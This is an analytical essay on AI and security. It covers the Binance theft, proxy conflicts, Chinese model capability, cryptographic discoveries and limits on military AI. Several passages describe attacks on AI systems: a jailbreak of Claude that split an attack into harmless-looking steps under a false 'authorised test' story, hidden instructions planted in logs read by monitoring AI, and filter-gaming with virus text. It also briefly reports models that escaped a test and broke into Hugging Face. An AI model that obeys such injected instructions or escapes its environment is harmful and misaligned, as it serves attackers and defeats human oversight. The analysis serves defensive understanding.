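*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who their colleagues were.

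In September the hackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, by posing on a recruitment platform as a project director at an invented company. During several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software missed the malware, and the hackers then erased their traces, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

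On 20 October the hackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They took almost $400 million in various currencies in the first transfers. They took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and about 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion.

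Binance had no procedure for revoking the hackers' access, so it lost time devising one during the theft. With help from other platforms, it froze about $2.85 billion, leaving the thieves with up to $3.5 billion.

The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the bureau tied it to TraderTraitor, a hacking campaign that US authorities had already linked to earlier thefts. North Korea denies any involvement. UN investigators say the country has stolen billions from cryptocurrency companies since 2017 and spent much of the money on ballistic missiles. Its whole economy probably produces around $30 billion a year, so the unfrozen money alone would be worth more than a tenth of that. A sum that large would easily justify five months of work by several people.

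### Patience, staff and the victim's own AI

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. Apart from the hijacked tool, the hackers relied on methods that Segal said did not require an AI model, including a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

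The hackers may still have used AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites researchers who say AI may also help them choose which companies to rob. But Greig notes that the tactics resemble those of dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years, a period that began before the release of ChatGPT. The method therefore already worked without AI, though AI may have made the preparation easier.

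The method depends on persistence. Binance says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts in 2026, including other fake job offers and malicious video-conferencing software. If the September attempt was the only one that got through, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%. At that rate, a defender who faces 58 independent attempts has a 64% chance of losing at least once. A gang that fears arrest might give up after ten failures, but a state can pay its hackers to carry on.

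AI agents may soon do some of this patient work. A program could keep hundreds of sham recruitment conversations going at once, and waiting would use almost no resources. A gang could then copy the first stages of the theft, but the gang would still need somewhere safe to work for five months and a way to launder the proceeds. According to the tracing firm Elliptic, the hackers moved the stolen money through about 12,000 wallets in roughly 40,000 transactions.

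The risk that a tool will be hijacked is also a reason to restrict AI. If the electricity company's AI is allowed to install software on the computers of all 200 engineers, an intruder who gains control of the AI can reach every one of them. If the AI can only propose an installation and each engineer has to accept it, the intruder has to fool the engineers one by one. This restriction is somewhat less convenient for the company but makes the intruder's work much harder.

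The cheapest remedies have little to do with AI. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects an interviewer is fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the interviewer means admitting to a job search. Companies could promise not to punish anyone for this, but Segal says almost none have.

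### Skills learned in smaller wars

Cartels and armed groups get much of their ability from war zones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war could make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI improves. They divide the danger into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

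The attempt rate is how often groups try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Because these factors multiply, moderate increases in more than one can greatly increase expected harm. If groups make 20% more attempts and each is 50% more likely to succeed, expected harm rises by 80%.

Kempkey and colleagues consider three ways the factors could rise. One is capability transfer, in which fighters learn a skill in a war and take it elsewhere, or a state hands weapons and training to a group it supports. This gives the group practical knowledge it can't download, such as how to get a drone past an opponent's defences.

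Mexican cartels have quickly taken up attack drones. They carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. But Kempkey and colleagues caution that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but attacks in Mexico had begun to increase before those reports, so the training doesn't explain the rise.

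Unlike a bomb-making manual, a chatbot can answer an attacker's questions, and the attacker doesn't have to reveal the plot to a human expert who might be an informer. Several attackers used AI for planning in 2025, though there is little evidence that it improved the results. An attacker still has to get the materials, build the weapon and deliver it.

AI-enabled coordination would help groups find partners and organise joint attacks. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money. AI might let another state build such a network faster by handling routine communication and logistics. This is the most speculative of the three ideas, because nobody has yet seen AI enable an alliance that was previously impossible.

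The table gives the paper's judgements of how likely each factor is to increase as AI advances. The paper uses the British intelligence scale, on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability transfer | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
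| AI-assisted planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The paper rates a near-term increase in severity as unlikely for every route. That could change if military AI starts to spread the same way drone skills do. Ukrainian units already use software that lets one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. A cartel with that software could attack with several drones at once without training a pilot for each.

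The ratings cover only the direction of change, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny. The paper also assumes these groups will obtain capable AI but doesn't forecast when. Kempkey and colleagues assess each route separately, although the routes may reinforce one another or partly reflect the same trend, which would then be counted twice. The paper is therefore more useful for identifying possible dangers than for estimating their size.

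### Borrowed tools and borrowed wars

A small group with a patron can draw on the patron's resources as well as its own, which the split thesis doesn't account for. Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Russia's use of Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine showed how they performed in combat, and Kempkey and colleagues describe how those lessons shaped systems that Iran later passed to both groups. A defender against the Houthis therefore also faces the results of Iranian engineering and Russian combat experience.

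Suppose a defender has ten times an armed group's resources, and a patron's tools make the group five times as strong. The defender's lead falls to two to one. Under the ratio formula, the tools raise the group's chance of success from 9% to 33% against an unrestricted defender, and from 17% to 50% against a defender that restrictions have made half as effective.

Patrons have reasons to be cautious about lending weapons. A group can hit the wrong target, lose the weapon to the enemy or reveal where it came from. An enemy can copy a weapon it captures, as the United States did with a Shahed drone. A patron with a frontier model could keep the weights and give the group only remote access, which it could cut off later. But the defender may be able to trace the traffic between the group and the patron. Deterring patrons also raises the problem of how to punish a state for what its proxies do.

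Middle-tier actors can also break the split by drawing great powers into their wars. A defender who prepared for an armed group may then face a peer rival within days. Kempkey and colleagues express the risk of direct escalation as

P = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The involvement rate is the chance that great powers back opposing sides in a conflict, and the escalation rate is the chance that this pushes them towards a direct fight. The de-escalation rate is the chance that they then step back. Suppose these rates are 30%, 10% and 90%. Each conflict then has a 0.3% chance of causing a great-power war. If AI-generated falsehoods or faster weapons lower the de-escalation rate to 80%, the risk doubles to 0.6%.

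The Cold War is the main evidence against this concern. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of conflicts without going to war with each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was real but that leaders managed it because they had hours to decide and established ways of talking to each other. In 1973, for example, a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led the United States to raise its nuclear alert level. The record is also consistent with a substantial risk. If 50 conflicts had each carried an independent 2% chance of superpower war, there would still have been about a 36% chance that none of them led to one.

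Proxies can also keep great powers from confronting each other directly. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and came much closer to a confrontation with NATO after it invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues therefore think the overall risk is somewhat likely to rise, though the increase may be small.

When a state backs an armed group, a restricted defender has a reason to keep the ban on automatic counterattacks. An AI that traced the group's drones to a control server and disabled it might be attacking a machine in the backing state's territory, with that state's soldiers beside it. A human check takes time but gives the defender a chance to avoid a larger war.

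### Holding on at ten to one

A defender with a tenfold lead can't ignore how much its restrictions weaken it, because a middle-tier attacker has the resources to try again. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 60% against a half-effective defender and 38% against an unrestricted one. Lifting every restriction would help, but the defender would still lose too often.

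The defender can recover most of the difference by restricting only the risky actions. If a fifth of the AI's work needs approval and is half as effective, while the rest is unaffected, the handicap h is 0.9. The attacker's chance is then 10%, about one percentage point more than against an unrestricted defender.

The effect of requiring approval also depends on which actions need it. An early account, Sabin's *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (2026), put the whole Binance theft at about 20 minutes. If an AI had needed to wait ten minutes for approval to freeze the wallets, half of that time would have passed before it could act. But requiring a person's approval for every unusually large transfer would have delayed the thieves instead. The approval would have to come from a device that couldn't be accessed with the wallet developers' credentials, which the hackers had. If such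 a rule stopped nine out of ten attacks that got past everything else, the chance of a loss over the 58 attempts on Binance would fall from 64% to about 10%.

The same reasoning applies to drones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to a substation in 36 seconds, so nobody has time to approve each response. Instead, the electricity company and the authorities could set the limits before an attack, allowing the AI to use nets or jamming against any drone inside a marked zone above the substation, and nowhere else.

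Against a patient attacker, the AI must also connect events that are months apart. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, estimates the intruders had access for about eight weeks before the theft. An AI that could read records from the whole company might have linked the June infection, the unfamiliar code in September and the unusual use of an internal tool in October. It would have needed very little permission to act. But an intruder who hijacked it could read the same records, so the company would have to guard it more closely than its other tools.

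A middle-tier attacker that fails dozens of times a year can also learn what the AI never does, so people or allies have to cover those gaps. Binance couldn't recover coins that had left its platform, but other companies could freeze some of them, and together they stopped 45% of the money. Allies can also offset a patron's help to the attacker. If a patron has reduced the defender's lead to two to one, an ally that doubles the defender's resources cuts the attacker's chance of success against a half-effective defender from 50% to 33%.

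Losses to such attackers will create pressure to loosen the restrictions. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that long conflicts could push governments to deploy AI with fewer checks and more power, though commanders may also prefer predictable systems. The Binance theft is a poor argument for loosening the restrictions, because an overly broad permission helped the thieves and people could have written the missing emergency procedure beforehand.

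## A rival power's frontier AI as the attacker

A peer rival has its own frontier model, spies, soldiers and large data centres, whereas North Korea, which the FBI blamed for the Binance theft of October 2026, has patient hackers but no frontier model. Only China currently comes close to the United States in AI, so most of the evidence on peer rivals concerns Chinese models and hackers.

### What a peer can do that a gang can't

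A state with its own frontier model decides what, if anything, the model refuses. It doesn't need an account that a developer can close, and no outside company sees its requests.

The defender also knows less about the attacking model. The electricity company can download the gang's model and try it on a copy of its own network, but it can't do this with a model that a rival keeps secret. It has to guess what that model can do from the models that the rival's companies publish.

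A state can also run many copies of its AI at once, and it can add more by adding chips. If a rival starts 1,000 intrusions in an hour and an engineer must spend ten minutes approving the response to each, the defenders need about 167 engineers who do nothing else.

Human approval has another weakness against a state, because it works only if the human is loyal and reachable. RAND gave planting an employee its highest score for an OC5 operation. If that employee is one of the engineers who approve the AI's actions, the rival can hold up any response it dislikes. A saboteur can also cut the line between the AI and the control room, leaving an AI that needs approval to wait indefinitely. The company therefore needs to decide beforehand, in a written rule, what the AI may do when it can't reach anyone.

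Physical force also makes recovery harder. If a gang switches off a substation, engineers can switch it back on, but a state could destroy the transformers with drones during the outage.

### Attacking the defender's AI

A rival power has the time and staff to target the defender's AI. If the electricity company uses a commercial product, the rival can buy the same one through a front company. Otherwise, the rival can try to steal the model's weights.

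A rival with a private copy of the company's AI can rehearse its attacks. Suppose the AI catches 99% of intrusions, so a gang that tries once has a 1% chance of getting past it. The rival can test 1,000 variations in its own data centre, find about ten that the copy misses and use one of those. The AI could then catch almost none of this rival's intrusions, although it still catches 99% in tests. Rehearsal works less well if the company retrains its AI often or has a second, unrelated model check the same logs.

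The rival can also choose some of what the defender's monitoring AI reads, and could hide instructions in emails, file names and log entries. An AI with few permissions can do little harm if it obeys them, so restrictions help the defender here. But the rival could also exploit the AI's safeguards. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 sent virology questions to a weaker model. If the defender's AI had a similar filter, malware padded with text about viruses might get a worse analysis than ordinary malware.

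### How far Chinese models are behind

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. It beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of the 35 tested hacking or biology. scaling01 put Kimi K3 less than two months behind the American frontier on an index of everyday usefulness, but it was about five months behind on Epoch's broader index.

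These figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as Kimi K3 is now. A defender also needs to know how long a rival will take to match today's best American model, which can be longer if that model was a large improvement over earlier ones. scaling01 estimated that the leading Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its announcement in April 2026, or between late October 2026 and late April 2027.

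| Source | Date | What it compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several abilities | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, everyday usefulness | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, general ability | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Time to match Mythos Preview | 6.6–12.5 months |

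Kimi K3 did worse at hacking, which matters more to an attacker than general ability. AISI and CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and asked it to turn them into attacks. The worst attacks let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this with none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it with 20 on average.

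The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 a test that AISI had earlier given to GLM-5.2, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models averaged step 28.5. Nobody was defending the network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking, but the testers had to switch off the safeguards on the American models.

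Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* was more positive. It found the model strong on self-contained security tasks and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at exploiting flaws. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers can't easily learn what is withheld from that model's customers.

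Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Such percentages can be of little use to a defender even when they are correct, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The gap also may not keep shrinking. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to as much as nine months.

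These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. The Chinese state may also have models that it doesn't show anyone.

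A defender with a lead can lose some time to restrictions and still be ahead. If American models are seven months ahead and safety tests take two months, American defenders still get each new capability five months before China does. If the two countries' models were level, the same tests would put American defenders two months behind. British defenders have this lead only if American companies share their best models with them.

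### What computing power adds

The lag in months doesn't measure how many copies of its models each side can run. scaling01 argues that in a war it would matter a great deal whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older, slower ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, and China about 15%. If models needed the same computing power in both countries, the United States could run about five copies for each Chinese one. The real ratio may be higher, because scaling01 finds that Chinese models generally need more computation to reach an answer.

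With a five-to-one American advantage, the simple ratio formula gives a Chinese attacker a 17% chance of success against an unrestricted American defender and a 29% chance against one that restrictions have made half as effective. That is a serious increase, but 29% is still well below the 50% chance the attacker would have against an unrestricted defender at parity.

The real advantage is smaller because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and a defender has to spread the rest over thousands of networks, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. If Kimi K3 finishes the simulated attack once in ten attempts and the best American model seven times in ten, 12 independent attempts by Kimi K3 are about as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt by the American model. However, the defenders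 of a closely monitored network would probably notice some of the failures.

Running more copies helps less when a model lacks an ability altogether. If Kimi K3 can't take over a browser, a million copies of it can't either. But 41 failures don't prove that it can't, because a model that succeeded on 5% of attempts would still have about a one-in-eight chance of failing 41 times in a row.

### The threat to British infrastructure

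In November 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, said in a speech that China was "best positioned to use AI for operations against our critical national infrastructure", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He thought it highly likely that China also has the intent. He described Russia as making sustained attempts to get into British military networks, and Iran as active around the world. All three countries have denied similar accusations.

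The judgement is about intent and ability, not a forecast that China will attack. The NCSC's forecast of an AI-powered attack on infrastructure by 2028 was about ransomware, which is mostly the work of criminals. Horne also expected the coming rise in incidents to come from old weaknesses, which a restricted AI can help repair.

### The campaign of 2025

The best-known case of a state apparently using AI to hack dates from September 2025. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. The hackers got into only a few of their targets.

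People chose the targets and built a framework that gave Claude its tasks. Claude would normally have refused, so they split the attack into small, harmless-looking steps and told Claude it was running an authorised test for a security firm. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

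Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its service in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and warned the victims and the authorities.

Some security researchers doubted how much this proved. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, that others could use to check the account or search their own networks. The hackers had relied mostly on tools that anyone can download, and most of the attacks had failed. Anthropic had also first described the attack as making thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

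The doubts are more about how well the automation worked than about whether someone tried it. The 80–90% figure also measures only the amount of work automated, and the few decisions that people made may have mattered most. But the models of 2025 were much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy test a year later.

Anthropic caught this campaign because the hackers were using its model. A similar group could now run Kimi K3 in a Chinese data centre, where no American company would see how the model was used, so the victims would have to notice the intruders themselves.

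Later evidence of AI-driven attacks by states is patchy. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports a count by Horne of more than one attack a day, but readers can't tell from that number alone how many involved AI. Anthropic has since caught Iranian units using Claude for propaganda and surveillance, and it has blocked state-backed scientists. None of these cases shows a peer state's own frontier model carrying out an attack from start to finish. Either this hasn't happened, or nobody has detected it and made it public.

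### A lead that nobody announces

A discovery is especially useful to a rival if the defender never hears of it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and are keeping their methods secret. The findings don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and both companies expect to move their own systems to these in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

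Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, the version that online finance uses.

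A rival that made such a discovery might tell nobody. Its spies could then read copied messages without the senders noticing, because decrypting a copy leaves no trace on the original. Old messages would be at risk as well as new ones. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. If a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and it changes its encryption in June 2027, anything a rival has recorded by then could still do harm in 2037.

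Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, so a third with similar models probably could too. The companies are withholding the exact timing, but suppose they found the weaknesses in October 2026 and China is seven months behind. A Chinese developer could then find them in May 2027, perhaps before the two companies have finished moving and well before the US government's 2030 deadline.

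A weakness that only a rival knows about might not stay secret for long either, if the defender's AI is allowed to look for it. A model that refused every request to attack a code would have missed these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This should keep such attacks from criminals, but it could also prevent independent cryptographers from finding the next weakness first.

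*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing such research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, but the two companies' separate discoveries support the argument. Goldwasser also accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a result. Anthropic took a similar approach in July, when it published its attacks on HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because they threatened no system in use.

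Moving to the new standards doesn't end the problem. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of those standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but became somewhat less confident in their long-term security. A defender who can't know what a rival has found should therefore be able to replace its encryption quickly more than once. It can prepare by listing where it uses each encryption method, which an AI with read-only access to its files can do.

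### Does parity plus a handicap mean defeat?

The pessimistic argument starts from the ratio formula. Under that formula, if two sides are evenly matched and the defender's effectiveness is then halved, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. Over dozens of attacks, the restricted defender will almost certainly lose some. Whether those losses amount to defeat depends on what the two sides are competing over and how much damage each loss does.

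Unlike the attacker, the defender owns its systems, so it can search them for flaws before the attacker sees them. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made this argument in an open letter in August 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses. A defender that finds and fixes all of its flaws first is safe even from a rival with equally capable AI.

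However, the defender has to finish in time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories gave organisations only months to prepare. Maintainers already have a long backlog of AI-found flaws, and some old equipment will never get a fix. So the advantage of owning the code is much weaker for an electricity company that depends on 20-year-old control systems than for a company like Microsoft.

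The expense of attacking well-protected targets is another reason for hope, but AI is reducing it. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168, and a state could easily afford a thousand times that. It is still hard to stay undetected in a monitored network and to learn enough about a particular power station to damage it. Using a secret method also risks losing it, since a defender who catches the attack can warn everyone else. A rival therefore has reason to save its best methods for a few important targets.

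A country can also lose many exchanges and survive. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Suppose a restricted defender loses to a peer 67% of the time but recovers in six hours, and an unrestricted one loses 50% of the time but needs three days. The expected outage per attack is four hours for the restricted defender and 36 hours for the unrestricted one.

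Recovery has limits that a peer can exploit. If repair crews can restore 30 substations a day, they can repair the damage from an attack on 30 in one day, but a simultaneous attack on 900 leaves some customers without power for a month. A rival could collect hidden ways into hundreds of networks over several years and use them all on the first day of a war. Fear of retaliation may deter it, but if it attacks anyway, the defender's recovery plans won't be enough.

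Stolen secrets can't be recovered. During the Second World War, Britain and its allies read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, while Germany kept trusting it. This wasn't the only reason Germany lost the war, and Germany sometimes blocked the codebreakers for months by changing its procedures. But it couldn't respond properly to an advantage it didn't believe the Allies had. A modern defender might be just as slow. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

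A peer can also look for what the restricted AI never does. Suppose the company's AI has 500 possible responses to an intruder, and its rules forbid five of them. A rival that tests for 20 of these responses a week, each with a small incident that looks like background noise, will have tested for all 500 in 25 weeks. It can then design its attack around the five it never saw, perhaps by running the attack from a server abroad that the AI may not touch. A gang could do this too, but is less likely to spend half a year on preparation.

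People have to cover these gaps, as they do against middle-tier attackers. A national cyber agency could take responsibility for foreign servers, and engineers could practise disconnecting the substations that the AI isn't allowed to disconnect. This works only if both can act fast enough.

So a defender with a restricted AI won't necessarily lose to a rival whose AI is equally capable. The defender is in real danger if the rival has an undetected lead or knows of a gap that nobody covers, and can also do damage too widespread or too secret to repair. A defender facing a peer therefore has reason to loosen restrictions on laboratory research before those on live systems. Letting an AI search for weaknesses in an isolated laboratory could uncover a rival's hidden lead, as the cryptographic discoveries suggest, without putting power stations at risk. Letting it act alone on live systems is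 riskier and does nothing to uncover the lead. Even the laboratory needs strong isolation, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

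## Whether a rival power's military and intelligence AI would run unrestricted

Restrictions put a defender at a disadvantage against an equally strong rival only if the rival's AI is less restricted. Even an authoritarian state may want some limits on its AI. It may reject a rule that protects foreign civilians but still insist that its AI obey orders, because obedience protects the state itself.

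### Three kinds of limit

Ethical and legal rules protect the people an AI might harm. They come from the laws of war, a country's own laws or the company that built the model, and may forbid the AI from choosing human targets or spying on citizens. Rules about reliability and obedience protect the commander, who needs an AI that carries out orders, stops when told to and leaves the army's own systems alone. Political control protects whoever governs by settling who may give the AI orders and which decisions only the president or the ruling party may make.

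Suppose a state has an AI that breaks into foreign networks. The state might let it attack hospitals, which a more scrupulous country would forbid. But the state would still want the AI to stay out of its own ministries, and would probably want a senior official to approve any attack that could start a war. If the official takes ten minutes to answer, the AI is delayed as much as it would be by a ten-minute wait for an approval meant to protect hospitals.

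### Why a state would limit its own AI

Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares an AI that doesn't share its owner's goals to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If a general orders such an AI to hack the enemy's servers, it might hack the general's servers instead because that is an easier way to control its own reward signal. On this view, a military needs alignment (making an AI reliably pursue its owner's goals), and a country gains nothing by being first to build a powerful AI without it.

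That argument is convincing for an AI that would turn on its owner, but less so for one that is merely unreliable, since armies have always used weapons that sometimes fail. Suppose an AI attacks 100 foreign networks, gets into 60 and damages five in neutral countries by mistake. A reckless government might accept that, but it would be much less willing to accept damage to five of its own networks. The need for obedience therefore limits a state's use of AI most on its own systems and least in attacks abroad.

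Fear of escalation gives a rival power another self-interested reason to limit its AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Any state that could suffer nuclear retaliation has reason to have a person assess such warnings before it launches weapons.

Rulers also fear their own armies. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Machines that obeyed whoever held the passwords would remove that obstacle. A ruler may therefore want several offices to approve important orders and no single general to control the best AI, even though these restrictions slow the army down.

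Finally, a military that relies on commercial models also gets the safeguards designed for the public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into this in 2025, when the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. These safeguards probably only delay a capable state, since it can ask its own companies for a version without them.

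### Why the limits may give way

In war, getting human approval can be slow or even impossible. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have built drones that can finish an attack without the pilot. An army that required approval until the last second would lose many drones to jamming.

Leaders may also drop limits because they think the first to act will win. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

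James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AI could make such a strike reliable, because nobody can rehearse it in the real world and the other side can use decoys, hide weapons or find different ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that moving first would be decisive could be enough to make them do it. Sarah Kreps sees the most danger in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that faster and more open development could be safer. That openness would be hard to get, since armies rarely publish what their best weapons can do.

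Limits on AI are easy to break in secret. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection that military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. A state could hide a changed software setting far more easily than the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

### What China says and does

China's public position, set out in a 2021 paper, is that weapons using AI should stay under human control and that people should be able to stop them at any time. In 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn to do things that nobody expected. Few generals would want a weapon with all these traits, and a drone that chose its own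 targets but had an off switch would seem to escape the ban.

These diplomatic papers may not match the orders that Chinese soldiers receive. China has published no rules for autonomous weapons as detailed as those of the United States. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but didn't endorse it.

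The most important commitment came two months later in Lima, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments had selfish reasons to agree, which makes the statement more believable. But it includes no way to check compliance, and it covers only the decision itself, so an AI could still choose which warnings reach the leader or recommend a response. It also leaves out hacking and conventional weapons.

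Many Chinese military writers worry about AI's reliability, while others are impatient to use it. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found experts who doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough or that the army had suitable data to train them. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American researcher, described how Chen Hanghui of China's Army Command College expected combat to become too fast for the human mind, forcing commanders to hand many decisions to machines. Articles by officers aren't orders, but they suggest that the Chinese military is arguing about how to balance reliability against speed, as other militaries are.

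China's ruling party is less likely to compromise on political control. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers since 2023. If Xi distrusts his generals, he might prefer AI systems to them, but he would be very unlikely to let them command those systems unsupervised.

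Political control could also make the AI perform worse. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and under a 2024 standard a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The rules don't apply to the army's internal systems, but companies train their commercial models to comply with them. If an intelligence model were built on one of those models and kept some of its tendency to refuse, it might be less likely to report that the leader's plan would fail. The army could remove that tendency with further training, but people might be afraid to ask for it.

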